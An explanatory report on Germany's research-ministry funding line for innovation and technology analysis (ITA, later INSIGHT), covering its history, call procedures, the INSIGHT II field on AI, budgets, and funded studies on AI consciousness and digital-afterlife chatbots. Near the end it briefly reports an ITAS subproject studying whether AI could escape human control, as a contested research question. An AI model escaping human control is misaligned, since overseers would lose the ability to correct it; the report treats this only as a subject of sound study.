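# The German research ministry's Innovations- und Technikanalyse: calls and studies on the effects of artificial intelligence

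## What is Innovations- und Technikanalyse, and how does the ministry award the money?

Innovations- und Technikanalyse (ITA, "innovation and technology analysis") is a funding line of Germany's federal research ministry. It pays for studies of how new technologies affect society, such as the effects of language models on schools or courts, but not for developing the technologies themselves. The line dates from 2000 and has been called INSIGHT since the early 2020s. The ministry was called the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) until 2025 and is now the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR).

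The September 2025 call for proposals, INSIGHT II, covers both the intended and the unintended consequences of technological and social innovations, according to the excerpts in *Förderung von Forschungsvorhaben im Rahmen von INSIGHT II*, a notice from BIO-PRO, the life-sciences agency of the state of Baden-Württemberg. Intended consequences need study too, because it is often unclear whether a technology does what its makers promised, and for whom. Research Connect's *BMFTR Seeking Interdisciplinary Projects on the Impact of Technological and Social Innovations*, an entry in a grants database, lists scientific, technical, social, ethical, legal, economic and political consequences, and gives AI as the first of the call's three subject areas.

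The ministry opened the funding line in 2000 with three topics: public acceptance of technology and consumer demand as an advantage for Germany as a business location, the evaluation of debates held online, and electronic democracy. An early project under the first topic examined the genetic engineering of plants. The researchers picked three cases (wheat that resists a fungal disease, wheat that people with coeliac disease could eat, and biodegradable plastic from modified plants) and interviewed key people involved with them. They also ran an online survey to see whether people change their minds about such a project once they learn its possible consequences, and found that people can. They attributed the technology's poor commercial performance mainly to unsolved scientific problems and undecided politicians, more than to public hostility.

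### From technology assessment to ITA

ITA grew out of an older field, Technikfolgenabschätzung (technology assessment, or TA). The ministry presented the new concept in autumn 2000. The following June, ministry official Corinna Brüntink (2001) explained it to the field in *Zum Konzept der Innovations- und Technikanalyse des BMBF*, published in the journal now called TATuP.

Her argument starts from the ministry's political aim of promoting innovation. Innovation, she wrote, depends on ethical, social, legal, economic and political conditions as much as on science and engineering, so the ministry has to consider them all together. Its specialist departments already thought about the consequences of what they funded. ITA was meant to add analysis across departments, with several disciplines working on the same question.

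According to Brüntink, older TA tended to start with a technology and examine what would follow from it. She thought studies increasingly started with a problem, such as health care, food supply or transport, and examined which technologies were relevant to it. Her reason was that these problems can't sensibly be treated separately, and neither can the technologies meant to solve them.

In her account, the study of consequences is a way to help innovation succeed rather than to warn people about it. The two aims overlap a good deal, because a technology that harms its users will usually sell badly sooner or later, but they can diverge, and a reader of ITA studies should know that the funding line started from the first.

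In 2001, German researchers were debating a related question, namely whom this advice was for. Introducing the journal's issue *Technikfolgenabschätzung und Industrie*, Armin Grunwald (2001) pointed out that TA had begun as advice for politicians, and that the change to ITA had considerably strengthened TA for business. The argument for the shift was that industry carried out 60 to 80 percent of research in Western countries, companies decided which products got made, and fewer and fewer people trusted politicians to steer technology. Grunwald thought this seemed to be the majority view by then. But he countered that societies were coming to depend more on innovation and to feel more of its indirect effects, so the need for advice in politics was growing too, and political bodies were still asking for it.

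A case in the same issue of the journal supports Grunwald's caution. Eckard Minx and Harald Meyer described how the carmaker DaimlerChrysler assessed the consequences of its products as part of its strategic management. The company looked for indirect and delayed effects, including society's reactions, and asked what it would have to do about them. Minx stressed that this was different from advising politicians. That seems right, because a company studies society's reaction in case it hurts the company, while a ministry has to care about effects even if they never hurt the company.

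The turn towards business did not last, at least in the official descriptions. In 2008 the ministry still wanted to fit ITA to the needs of people in politics, business, science and education, according to VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik's *ITA-Forum 2008* (2008), a press notice for a conference that November. The Bundesregierung's *Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation 2020* (2020), the federal government's report to parliament on research, describes ITA's purpose as support for future innovation policy. It refers to companies only through the "economic requirements" that ITA weighs together with technical possibilities and social values, but it says that ITA deliberately involves citizens in assessing consequences.

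### Five years ahead, under a new name

The 2020 report describes ITA alongside a second activity called foresight, which differs mostly in how far ahead it looks. ITA covers about the next five years and weighs a topic's opportunities against its risks. Foresight covers a much longer period and is used to find topics that might matter. According to the BMBF's *Social innovations and future analysis*, the ministry has run foresight processes since 1990, with a horizon of 15 years. The cycle that began in September 2019 opened with the question of how values are changing in Germany, and a panel of 17 experts from different disciplines supported the cycle.

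AI changes a lot in five years, and a study that has to win a competition before it starts uses up part of that horizon before anyone reads a result. This is a real weakness in a funding line meant to inform policy early. The delay matters less for questions that change more slowly, such as liability or what people come to expect of a machine.

The ministry adopted the name INSIGHT sometime between May 2020, when the government's report still used the old name, and March 2023, when the foresight cycle that the ministry's page presents as current ended. AI was already on the agenda under the old name. The University of Bremen's *Jutta Günther at the ITAFORUM 2019 in Berlin* (2019) lists AI, digitalisation and cultural diversity among the topics of the two-day conference the ministry held in Berlin in February 2019.

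The ministry said it chose the new name to underline the role of social innovations, meaning new practices and ways of organising things, such as car sharing or microloans for small businesses. It also wanted to stress how many themes and disciplines the line covers. The method changed little, as the ministry presents INSIGHT as the continuation and further development of ITA, with the same five-year horizon and the same aim of supplying results to policymakers. Fraunhofer ISI, a research institute that regularly works on such questions for the line, gives the full title as "Insight – interdisciplinary perspectives on societal and technological change".

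For INSIGHT II, the ministry replaced the second half of that title with "disruptive innovations". It also described the projects it wanted as *Innovationsfolgenabschätzung*, the assessment of the consequences of innovation. This term brought back the word *Folgen* (consequences), which the ministry had dropped from the older term *Technikfolgenabschätzung* a quarter of a century earlier, when it coined "innovation and technology analysis" in 2000.

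The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) does work that sounds similar to the ministry's funding line, but it advises parliament and its committees. It has done so since 1990 under a contract with the Bundestag, according to TAB's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2001* (2002). The two are easy to confuse, partly because the institute that runs TAB, the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, has also worked for the ministry's funding line.

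The ministry also funds research on the ethical, legal and social aspects of the life sciences (ELSA) alongside ITA. The chapter *Gesellschaftlicher Zusammenhalt, Städte und Regionen* in the government's 2026 Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation describes this research and mentions ministry-funded projects on AI in science communication. This fits what Brüntink wrote in 2001 about departments that deal with the consequences of their own fields. The AI studies under ITA and INSIGHT therefore account for only part of what the ministry spends on studying the effects of AI.

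### How a project gets its money

The ministry first issues a call by publishing a funding guideline that sets out the topics, who may apply and on what terms. Applicants then submit an outline (Projektskizze), a short proposal that allows ideas with no chance to be rejected before anyone works on a full application. Outlines for INSIGHT II were due by 3 November 2025, according to *Förderinfo vom 19.09.2025* (2025), a newsletter for researchers from Forschungsportal Sachsen-Anhalt. Anyone who first heard of the call there had a little over six weeks, which is not much time to bring together, say, lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists to work on one question.

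After that, the procedure follows the usual pattern of German federal project funding. A project manager (Projektträger), an outside body that runs the call for the ministry, checks the outlines against the criteria in the guideline. The applicants with the best outlines then write a full application with a work plan and a detailed budget. In a joint project (Verbundprojekt), the partners usually share one outline, but each institution applies for its own grant. A single study can therefore appear as several entries, each with its own sum, in the Förderkatalog, the federal government's public database of funded projects.

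The ministry decides which projects to fund within its budget, and applicants have no legal claim to the money, however good their proposal. Successful applicants receive a grant that they do not have to repay, provided they spend it on the project and keep to the conditions. A grant supports the researchers' own project, and the findings remain theirs to publish, whereas a ministry that commissions a report buys the result and can use it as it likes. The ministry influences the research mostly at the start, when it chooses the topics and projects.

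During the research, the project manager pays out the money, reads the interim reports and handles requests to change the plan. At the end, the researchers account for their spending and submit a final report. The project manager for INSIGHT II is VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik GmbH (VDI/VDE-IT), a Berlin company owned by two German engineering associations. It was already involved in 2008, when its press office issued the conference notice.

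The ministry also takes advice from outside. An ITA discussion circle existed by 2001 and devoted its June meeting that year to technology assessment and industry. A formal advisory circle for ITA first met in Berlin on 24 October 2014, and Michael Decker of ITAS spoke there about how the funding line had developed. The date comes from a list of talks on the web page of *ITA monitoring*, an ITAS project that looked for new topics on the ministry's behalf. No account of what the INSIGHT advisory circle (Beratungskreis) does today has come to light, so applicants can't tell whether it only suggests themes for future calls or also comments on individual proposals.

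No public figure was found for the line's annual budget either. The BMBF's draft budget, *Entwurf zum Bundeshaushaltsplan 2025* (2024), puts the ministry's total planned spending for 2025 at about €22.3 billion. Its table of contents divides this into chapters and groups of items, such as one for new, critical and key technologies, but lists no separate group for ITA or INSIGHT. Even a separate item would not show how much goes to research, because the BMBF books its project managers' costs under the same items as the grants they manage. Calculating a total requires adding up the individual awards in the Förderkatalog.

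## What have the calls asked researchers to study about AI?

Among the calls whose topics are known, INSIGHT II of September 2025 is the only one with a field for AI. In the previous call, researchers who wanted to study AI had to propose it under another heading.

| | First INSIGHT call | INSIGHT II |
|---|---|---|
| Published | By February 2021 | 8 September 2025 |
| Outlines due | 4 March 2021 | 3 November 2025, noon |
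| Set topics | Blockchain, digital education, hydrogen, social innovation | The new generation of AI, human enhancement |
| Open field | Yes | Yes |
| Longest project | No figure found | 24 months |
| Ceiling for one project | No figure found | €800,000 in the set topics, €400,000 in the open field |
| Place of AI | No field of its own | First of the two set topics |

No text of an ITA call from 2014 to 2019 has been found, although the ministry normally publishes its guidelines in the Bundesanzeiger, the federal gazette. The calls may still have covered AI. AI was on the programme of the ministry's ITA conference in February 2019, and Fraunhofer ISI's *Innovation and Technology Analysis (ITA/INSIGHT)* lists a study of AI in human genetics among the institute's ITA projects. Without the call texts, it is impossible to tell whether the ministry asked for such a study or the researchers came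 up with the idea themselves.

### The first INSIGHT call

Universität Hohenheim's *Förderdepesche Februar*, a funding newsletter from February 2021, reprints the call's topics at length, so the ministry had adopted the new name by then. The call still used the old name too, because it required projects in the open field to have a clear link to the general aims of ITA.

The ministry invited researchers in every field, from law to engineering, and accepted both single-institution and joint projects. It also hoped for better methods of assessing consequences.

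Three of the four set topics reflected the federal government's concerns at the time. It had published a strategy for blockchain (a way of keeping shared records that are hard to falsify) in September 2019 and one for hydrogen in June 2020, and the pandemic had pushed schools into remote teaching. The fourth, social innovation, was more about method. The ministry wanted to know how to measure the effects of a social innovation, which data already existed and how Germany could monitor such innovations permanently.

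None of the topic descriptions mention AI, but the one on digital education comes closest. The ministry asked whether digital teaching allows more individual support, and whether people would define success in learning differently once software could measure it in new ways. A study of AI tutors could have answered both questions. Most of the other questions under this topic concerned the pandemic and its aftermath, such as whether digital learning reduced or entrenched social inequality, and how physical distance affected the way children learn to get on with each other.

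In its 2021 blockchain topic, the ministry treated proving who created a work as a possible use for blockchain, alongside protecting sensitive data. Generative AI has since made the problem of proving authorship more pressing. The ministry also asked whether anyone could uncover fraud that relied on a blockchain.

Researchers could otherwise propose questions about AI under the open field. The ministry welcomed exploratory work there, meant more to broaden ITA's knowledge than to confirm existing findings, and accepted new methods that had no established standard.

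The projects that the ministry brought together in Berlin on 5 and 6 December 2022 followed much the same pattern. The programme, BMBF's *INSIGHT Forum 2022* (2022), lists 15 project presentations: four on hydrogen, two on social innovation, four on digital education and five in an open field. No group was devoted to AI, though a project on digital education may well have looked at it.

These groups match the fields of the 2021 call except for blockchain, so the projects very probably came from that call. The programme contains no explanation for blockchain's absence. Perhaps no blockchain proposal was good enough, or perhaps the ministry funded blockchain projects that didn't present.

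The programme also shows some of what the INSIGHT advisory circle did in 2022. Michael Decker chaired it, and its members acted as patrons of the four fields. They introduced each group of projects and then joined the researchers in workshops. This work came after the projects had been selected, and the programme does not show whether the members had any say in which ones the ministry chose.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days before the forum opened. The ministry had set the topics almost two years earlier, so nobody could have expected several projects on chatbots. The ministry's delay in publishing another call is harder to excuse. If INSIGHT II was the second call in the series, as its name suggests, the ministry published no further call until September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. By then, hundreds of millions of people were using such systems,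 and researchers could study many of the effects as they happened instead of anticipating them.

### INSIGHT II and its field for AI

The full title of field 1 begins with "the new generation of artificial intelligence", which presumably means systems that generate text, images and speech. The ministry wanted to know how they affect social interaction, art and culture. According to BIO-PRO, it asked for an analysis of how using AI in these areas could affect possible futures, and expressly ruled out projects on the technical development and practical application of AI.

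The line between application and use is not entirely clear. A team could study how actors and audiences respond to a play that a playwright wrote with a language model, but it could not request funding to build a better model for writing plays. The distinction is harder to draw if researchers put a chatbot in a museum to observe visitors, because they would be applying AI to study its effects. Such a trial is probably acceptable when it serves as a research method and the chatbot is not the product, though a cautious applicant would have checked with the project manager.

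The ministry accepted only joint projects in this field, because it wanted researchers to analyse several dimensions of the effects together. The partners had to take an explicitly interdisciplinary or transdisciplinary approach. In transdisciplinary research, people from outside academia, such as musicians or social workers, take part in the research itself.

Summaries of the call differ on whether field 1 also covers vocational education. BIO-PRO and Universität Hohenheim's *Förderdepesche September 2025* (2025) leave it out. Schrötter (2025) includes it in the Saxony-Anhalt newsletter *Forschungsportal-Mailliste DE-Förderinfo*, as does Universität Bielefeld's *FFT-Newsletter 19/2025 für die Geistes- und Sozialwissenschaften* (2025).

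A copying error seems unlikely, though only the ministry's official text can settle this. Both newsletters use the longer wording in nearly the same sentence about the focus of the current funding period, while the shorter wording appears as the title of the field. The ministry probably used both in one guideline, the longer in the introduction and the shorter as the heading. For a team that wanted to study, say, apprentices who learn a trade with an AI tutor, the wording could make a difference of up to €400,000, because a project that did not fit field 1 had to go to the open field, which had a lower funding ceiling.

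The ministry also changed how far ahead it wanted researchers to look. The 2021 call had kept ITA's horizon of about five years, while INSIGHT II refers to short-term and medium-term "futures", in the plural. The ministry asked researchers to compare different paths an innovation might take and to consider its effects on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. This is an improvement for AI, because informed people disagree so much about the next five years that a study based on a single forecast could be out of date before it was published.

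### Human enhancement and the open field

Field 2, human enhancement, means using drugs or technical aids to extend people's abilities, not necessarily for medical reasons. The ministry divided it into physical, genetic and mental or neurological enhancement. Applicants also had to consider effects on health, and here too the ministry accepted only joint projects.

The ministry limited the field of enhancement to technical or medical approaches to self-optimisation that intervene in the body without a medical reason, along with borderline cases. An implant that uses AI to interpret brain signals would therefore fit if a healthy person wanted it. A phone app probably would not, although an AI assistant that helps a healthy person think faster might count as enhancement under the general definition.

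Field 3 was for projects that did not fit the other two. The ministry wanted them to look beyond the "so-called megatrends" to niches, including early signs of a trend (weak signals), unexpected paths of innovation, and cases in which people give up a practice or technology (*Exnovation*). It invited exploratory and even avant-garde questions, and again allowed methods without an established standard.

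Applicants had to choose one field for each project, but they could submit several outlines if the projects differed enough.

### Who could apply, and what the money buys

Universities, other research institutes, companies and civil society organisations such as associations and foundations could all apply. The ministry particularly wanted applications from small and medium-sized companies. Each recipient needed a base in Germany by the time the ministry paid out the grant. For a company, a branch was enough, so under this rule a foreign AI developer with a German branch could have joined a project about the effects of its own products.

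Applicants had to write their outlines in German and submit them online to VDI/VDE-IT. Universities and non-commercial institutes could expect the ministry to cover their project costs in full, according to Research Connect.

The ceiling of €800,000 applies to the whole grant for a project, not to each partner. If three partners share it equally over the full 24 months, the calculation is:

€800,000 ÷ 3 partners ÷ 2 years ≈ €133,333 per partner per year

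A full-time researcher with a doctorate costs a German university very roughly €80,000 to €90,000 a year, including the employer's contributions. Each partner could therefore employ one and have about €45,000 a year left for student assistants, a survey, travel and public events. This is enough for a decent interview study or a modest representative survey in each discipline, but not for following thousands of users of AI companions for years, which the 24-month limit would rule out anyway.

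In the open field, a single institution could get up to €400,000, or €200,000 a year over the same period. That is 50% more than each of the three partners receives in the example, and the institution would have no partners to coordinate with. The ministry offered a larger total for AI, but under its rule on joint projects, each institution could receive less.

The limit of 24 months is fairly short for the ministry. A call on cultural heritage, open in the same weeks, offered up to three years. A shorter project suits a subject that changes as fast as AI, but it leaves little time to deal with problems. A team that needs six months to hire its staff, for example, loses a quarter of its time.

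Recipients may use their results only in Germany, the rest of the European Economic Area and Switzerland. This is probably a standard clause, since Schrötter gives the same wording for the cultural heritage call. It makes more sense for an invention that a company might manufacture abroad. It seems odd for research of this kind, because it can hardly stop people elsewhere from reading the resulting journal articles, which the ministry counts as a sign of success.

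### How the ministry judges success

The ministry set out four groups of indicators for the final assessment of a project, and which ones apply depends on the kind of project. In the group on interdisciplinarity, the ministry considers whether the researchers described unintended consequences and alternative paths of innovation, how many partners from different disciplines they involved, and what they contributed to interdisciplinary publications and conferences.

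The ministry also assesses communication and policy advice. It wants results that lay people can understand and that meet the needs of society and policymakers. It counts dialogue events and the people involved in them, and looks at the reach of the project's communication and how often people interacted with it. It also considers how many publications the researchers wrote for politicians and officials, how those readers received them, and whether the media or civil society groups took up the findings.

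To assess a project's contribution to the specialist debate, the ministry counts journal articles and conference papers and considers whether the researchers took part in networking events. Public participation is optional. Researchers who include it can report how many workshops they held, how many citizens took part, and whether the citizens' feedback influenced the final results.

Most of these indicators measure activity or attention. They are easy to check, and some are better than they look, because an official reading a study and responding to it is decent evidence that the study was useful. But none of them measures whether the researchers were right. A team that predicts an alarming effect on friendship will probably get more press coverage than one that finds hardly any effect, even if the second team is right. The ministry couldn't test a medium-term forecast at the end of a two-year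 project, but it could ask researchers to state their expectations precisely enough for someone to check them later, which none of the indicators covers.

### Where questions about AI governance and safety fit

Questions about rules for AI fit into field 1 if they concern social interaction, art or culture, since the ministry wanted researchers to cover legal, ethical and political aspects. For example, a project could examine whether labels on AI-generated images make people trust real photographs less, or how the law should treat a singer's voice that someone else has cloned. Some safety questions also fit because they concern effects on social interaction, such as whether people become emotionally dependent on companion chatbots or whether chatbots manipulate them during long conversations.

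Proposals on AI in courts, public administration or hiring would mostly have had to go to the open field. So would proposals on general questions of governance, such as who should be liable when an AI agent causes damage or who should audit the companies that develop the models. Besides the lower ceiling, applicants there would have faced the difficulty that the ministry wanted the field to look beyond megatrends, and AI is clearly a megatrend. A study of towns that bought an AI system and then abandoned it would have been a much stronger candidate than a broad study of AI regulation, because it deals with both a niche and *Exnovation*.

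The published summaries of INSIGHT II do not mention humans losing control of AI systems, the use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons, tests for dangerous capabilities, or international agreements on AI. Social scientists and lawyers could have proposed some of these subjects for the open field, perhaps as weak signals. Technical safety research, such as training a model to behave as its developers intend, falls under the exclusion in field 1 and does not suit a funding line that pays for the study of consequences.

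The ministry did use the term "AI governance" that September, in a different call that Universität Hohenheim lists in the same newsletter. The call offered money for German and South African teams to develop and apply AI together in areas such as health, farming and energy. The teams were also supposed to consider education, the ethics of AI and AI governance. The ministry explained in parentheses that it meant what hinders AI and how AI can contribute to the development of society.

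## Which AI studies has the line paid for, and what did they find?

The best-documented AI study under ITA is KI-Bewusstsein ("AI consciousness"), which received €335,000 to examine whether AI could become conscious. Under INSIGHT, the ministry paid for Edilife, a study of chatbots and avatars that imitate dead people.

| Project | Recipient | Dates | Award | Line and call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
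| KI-Bewusstsein | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) | 2019 to 2021 | €335,000 | ITA, call not identified |
| Edilife | University of Tübingen and Fraunhofer SIT | 1 July 2022 to 29 February 2024 | No figure found | INSIGHT, probably the 2021 call |
| AI in human genetics | Fraunhofer ISI | No dates found | No figure found | ITA, call not identified |

A project's reference number helps show where its money came from. KI-Bewusstsein has the number 16ITA202, and the two Edilife grants have 16INS114A and 16INS114B. Some studies that sound as if they belong to the line have numbers beginning with 01IS, and the ministry paid for them by another route.

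### Could AI become conscious?

The full title of KI-Bewusstsein means roughly "clarifying the suspicion that consciousness is emerging in artificial intelligence". German doctors use the same phrase, *Abklärung des Verdachts*, when they examine a patient for a possible illness. Karsten Wendland, a computer scientist at ITAS, led the project. In KIT's *Auf dem Weg zur selbst-bewussten KI?* (2019), Wendland explained that some people thought conscious machines were impossible, while others believed that conscious AI already existed and was hiding from us. Wendland wanted to demystify the subject.

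There was little systematic research on AI consciousness to build on. According to ITAS's *Clarification of suspicion of consciousness in artificial intelligence (AI consciousness)*, scientists who studied the subject risked their reputations. Meanwhile, AI researchers and marketing departments encouraged the idea that AI could be conscious by talking about robots that "think" or "feel".

The team planned to start by surveying specialist and public debates through expert interviews and a bibliometric media analysis, which uses counts of publications to trace how a subject is discussed. The researchers hoped to identify the typical positions, arguments and ways of speaking. They would then bring together experts who did not normally talk to each other in workshops and symposia, and afterwards present the results to the public through dialogue events, podcasts, brochures and a website.

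This was a lot to do for €167,500 a year, which would pay for about two researchers with doctorates and little else. The project was due to end in December 2020, but ITAS gives 2021 as its final year.

Part of the survey appeared early. Heil, Wadephul and Wendland (2019), in *Robotik und die Zuschreibung von Bewusstsein*, described five main ways in which groups around the world were trying to produce conscious machines:

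- Some developers copied selected abilities of people or animals, such as mapping their surroundings or moving without collisions, and simply called the result consciousness. Robot vacuum cleaners can already do both.
- Others hoped to find the structures and processes in the brain that give rise to consciousness (its neural correlates) and rebuild them. Nobody had identified them, and neuroscientists disagreed about whether they exist.
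- A third approach used neuromorphic computers, which imitate the brain and can change the functions of their hardware as well as their programs. The developers hoped to make use of quantum effects, and already held European patents.
- The makers of robots such as Sophia, a talking machine with a human face, wanted them to look as if there might be something more inside.
- Some people were waiting for consciousness to arrive by itself, either because a system had become complex enough or because a soul or field had entered it from outside. A few suspected that extraterrestrial AI had already infiltrated our networks.

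I think only the second and third of these are research that could teach anyone much about consciousness. But the list is useful because it shows how little the groups had in common. Their questions ranged from how a vacuum cleaner avoids a chair to whether a machine could have a soul.

Heil and colleagues also distinguished six meanings of "consciousness": being awake, paying attention, being in a conscious state, feeling, acting on purpose, and being aware of one's own thoughts and feelings. They thought engineers could imitate all but the last. Engineers often called such imitations "consciousness" and ignored how they differed from human experience, because the difference didn't matter for their work.

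The article's main conclusion was that machine consciousness was, as far as anyone knew in 2019, something people attributed to machines that did not have it. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers had good grounds for saying that nobody had shown a machine to be conscious. To say that no machine was conscious, they would also have needed a theory of what consciousness requires, and Heil and colleagues themselves pointed out that the answer depends on which theory one accepts. The conclusion also fits poorly with the neutral stance on the substance of the debate that Wendland had promised when the project was announced.

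I also think the article puts too much weight on self-awareness, which it treats as what people usually mean by "real" consciousness. A mouse can presumably feel pain without reflecting on itself, and if we want to know whether we could harm a machine, the more important question is whether it can feel anything.

None of the survey's five approaches describes a language model trained on huge amounts of text, although such models are now the main reason people ask whether AI is conscious. The point about attribution has aged much better, because it concerns people's reactions and doesn't depend on how the machine works.

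### What the experts disagreed about

The project's most visible product was a podcast, *Selbstbewusste KI* ("Self-aware AI"), which started in September 2020. Wendland wanted to get the subject out of its "corner of secrecy", according to KIT's *Neuer Forschungspodcast „Selbstbewusste KI“* (2020). The 12 guests included philosophers, a lawyer, a theologian, a science fiction writer and several people trying to build conscious machines.

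Their disagreements are clear from the episode titles, which *Das große Staffelfinale* (Wendland, Lahn and Vetter, 2021) lists with the transcript of the last episode. The psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs argued that there is no consciousness without life. The neuroscientist Christof Koch called consciousness a causal power and not a clever programming trick, while the robotics researcher Junichi Takeno expected robots to become conscious soon. So the team kept its promise to include bold positions, regardless of its own views.

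For the finale, Wendland had planned a symposium at the Futurium, a museum in Berlin, but everyone had to stay at home. Instead, seven of the guests joined a video call with a philosophy class from a school in Bensheim. The episode appeared in November 2021, almost a year later than KIT had announced.

One student pointed out that electrodes can change how people experience themselves, and asked whether someone could therefore program consciousness into an AI. Fuchs replied that the electrodes only work because they stimulate a living organism, and that a robot might react to the same stimulus but would not feel anything.

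Ralf Otte, a professor of AI who was trying to give machines consciousness, agreed that intelligence and consciousness are different. Otte argued that engineers could build systems that learn and, in a mathematical sense, think, but that they had no idea how to build consciousness. Otte left open whether consciousness needs a living body.

The philosopher Janina Loh pointed out that we can't directly observe consciousness in other people either, so we assume that beings who look and behave like us also have inner lives like ours. Fuchs objected that we normally perceive other people as having feelings rather than infer it, and that children learn over time which things don't have them. The theologian Joachim Weinhardt wasn't convinced, because small children hit a chair that has hurt them and so must somehow learn the difference.

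If Fuchs is right, people who talk to a fluent chatbot will tend to perceive a mind without deciding to, and will have to make an effort to set that impression aside. Warning them that it is "only a program" might then help less than one would hope. But neither Fuchs nor Weinhardt offered measurements, and an experiment could test how people react to such a warning.

### Two possible mistakes

In May 2022, Wendland gave a speech at a Catholic convention in Stuttgart, on a panel with Winfried Kretschmann, the premier of Baden-Württemberg. Wendland did not mention the grant in the speech, but drew on several years of work on the same question. Wendland (2022) said in *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?* that hardly any researchers who study the subject expected the digital computers of the time to develop phenomenal consciousness, but gave no figures for how many researchers this covers or how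 sure they were.

Most of the speech's value lies in two scenarios in which people misjudge whether machines are conscious. In one, machines only imitate us, but so well that activists campaign for their rights and lawmakers believe them. In the other, machines become conscious but people take them for good imitations, a mistake that would have serious consequences for the machines. Wendland also asked who would have the authority to forbid a machine to think, and wanted engineers to learn enough ethics to deal with such questions themselves.

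A few years later, Wendland discussed the scenarios again in *Technology Assessment Meets AI Romance*, an interview with the German technology news site heise online. By then, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had hired a researcher to study the welfare of AI systems, and an American organisation was campaigning for AI rights. The interviewer suggested that one of the scenarios had almost come true. Wendland replied that scenarios describe possible futures so that people can decide which ones they would rather avoid, and that they are not prophecies.

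The caution is justified. Campaigners for AI rights would probably appear in both scenarios, because some people in each would believe that machines are conscious. The existence of such campaigners shows that people attribute consciousness to AI, but not whether that attribution is wrong.

Wendland still saw nothing to suggest that consciousness could arise in current digital technology, but thought it would be scientifically bold to rule it out for the future. This position is more careful than the 2019 article's, and I think it is better. Wendland also expected a "de-romanticization" of AI within a few years, as people got used to it. That may well happen with office software, but it seems less likely with companion chatbots, because people can grow more attached to something they use every day.

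Well over half of the 34 publications and presentations that ITAS lists for the project are talks, to audiences ranging from students in Mumbai to the German association of chimney builders. The academic output includes two book chapters and a journal article from 2022, *Demystifying Artificial Consciousness*. This balance is reasonable for a project meant to inform the public, and Wendland reached people who are unlikely to read a philosophy journal.

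### Chatbots of the dead

Edilife dealt with a narrower question and a product people can already buy, a chatbot or avatar that imitates a person after death. Companies can make one from the person's messages, photos and voice recordings. The project's name is short for the German for "ethics, law and security of digital afterlife".

The ethics centre at the University of Tübingen carried out the project with Fraunhofer SIT, an institute for IT security in Darmstadt that also contributed legal expertise. According to the University of Tübingen's *Ethik, Recht und Sicherheit des digitalen Weiterlebens*, the researchers wanted to survey the existing services, anticipate how they would develop and work out what could be done about them. They also used participatory methods to bring in views from outside academia.

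The subject suits this mix of disciplines. The EU's data protection law does not apply to the dead, so a lawyer has to work out who may decide what happens to a dead person's messages. Security matters because anyone who got hold of the avatar could use the dead person's voice to ask a grieving family for money. Even a lawful and secure service might make it harder for someone to accept a death, which is a question for ethics and psychology.

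The final report, *Ethik, Recht und Sicherheit des digitalen Weiterlebens* by Ammicht Quinn, Heesen and colleagues, came out in January 2025. It combines their findings with proposals for designing and handling digital afterlife avatars and chatbots. ATHENE, the cybersecurity research centre to which Fraunhofer SIT belongs, says in its notice *Study "Ethics, law, and security of digital afterlife" published* (2025) that digital afterlife services are becoming a promising growth market.

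Edilife shows that the line can fund a subject early but can be slow to produce results. The researchers began five months before the release of ChatGPT, so they had chosen their subject before most people had talked to a convincing chatbot. But if the project came from the 2021 call, as its dates suggest, almost four years passed between the deadline for outlines and the final report, which is most of the five years that ITA is supposed to look ahead.

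### AI studies that the ministry paid for in other ways

In 2021 "KI – Mensch – Gesellschaft", a project at the social research institute ISF München, invited bids for ten expert reports at €50,000 each. Together they would cost more than KI-Bewusstsein. The resulting book, *Künstliche Intelligenz, Mensch und Gesellschaft* (ed. Heinlein and Huchler, 2024), gives the reference number 01IS20095, so the money did not come from ITA.

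The ministry also paid for "Systemic and Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence" (number 01IS23075), a project based at ITAS. As part of the project, ITAS asked outside experts to assess existential risks. One subproject examined whether AI could escape human control. According to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, the team planned to review the literature and then run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and see the group's answers in between.

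Three members of the team, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, later examined 81 peer-reviewed papers for the unstated assumptions behind fears of an AI catastrophe. They write in *AI going rogue?* that it remains highly contested whether AI could outgrow human control. Reviewing only peer-reviewed papers limits what they can show about the wider debate, because many of the main arguments about AI risk first appeared in books, blog posts and reports from AI companies.

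Reinhard Heil, who led this subproject, also co-wrote the 2019 article on machine consciousness. The small ITA project quite possibly helped ITAS build the knowledge it needed for the later work, although the overlap in staff doesn't prove it.

In 2026, Heil's group started another ministry-funded study, on how generative AI changes knowledge production. The researchers are looking at why scientists trust such systems, and are interviewing people at research institutions, libraries and publishers. ITAS's *How is generative AI changing knowledge production?* describes the study as a continuation of the project on systemic and existential risks, although its subject and date would fit INSIGHT II.

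Teams funded under INSIGHT II will need longer to report, because a project that started in 2026 could run into 2028.

### How much money is it?

The only award with a known sum is the €335,000 for KI-Bewusstsein. The ministry's AI action plan of August 2023 put its spending on AI at more than €1.6 billion for the legislative period that began in 2021. The two figures cover different years, so the comparison is only rough:

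€335,000 ÷ €1.6 billion ≈ 0.02%

The share for ITA and INSIGHT must be higher, since the sums for Edilife and the genetics study are missing. But even ten awards of the same size would come to only about 0.2%. Studying the effects of AI is much cheaper than developing it, so nobody should expect equal shares. Still, if the real figure is close to this, the ministry could double its AI studies under the line at little extra cost.

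Spending on AI is hard to check. The Bundesregierung's *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* records that when the opposition CDU/CSU group asked about the action plan in 2023, it complained that the ministry had published only a short summary on its website. In another answer to parliament, the Bundesregierung pointed out that AI increasingly plays a part in research projects on other subjects. Someone therefore has to decide whether, for example, a cancer study that uses AI to read scans counts as spending on AI.

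Economists at the research institute ZEW in Mannheim studied a similar problem for the ministry. In *Identifizierung von Querschnittsthemen in Projekten der Direkten Projektförderung des BMBF*, Krieger, Rammer and Breithaupt (2020) tested whether text analysis could pick out the digitalisation projects among 70,460 ministry grants. There are too many project descriptions for anyone to read them all, so software has to recognise a subject from the applicants' wording.

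A search of titles for "künstliche Intelligenz" would miss Edilife, for example, because its official title mentions ethics, law, security and digital afterlife, but not artificial intelligence, chatbots or algorithms. A broader search for "digital" would find it, along with thousands of projects that have nothing to do with AI.

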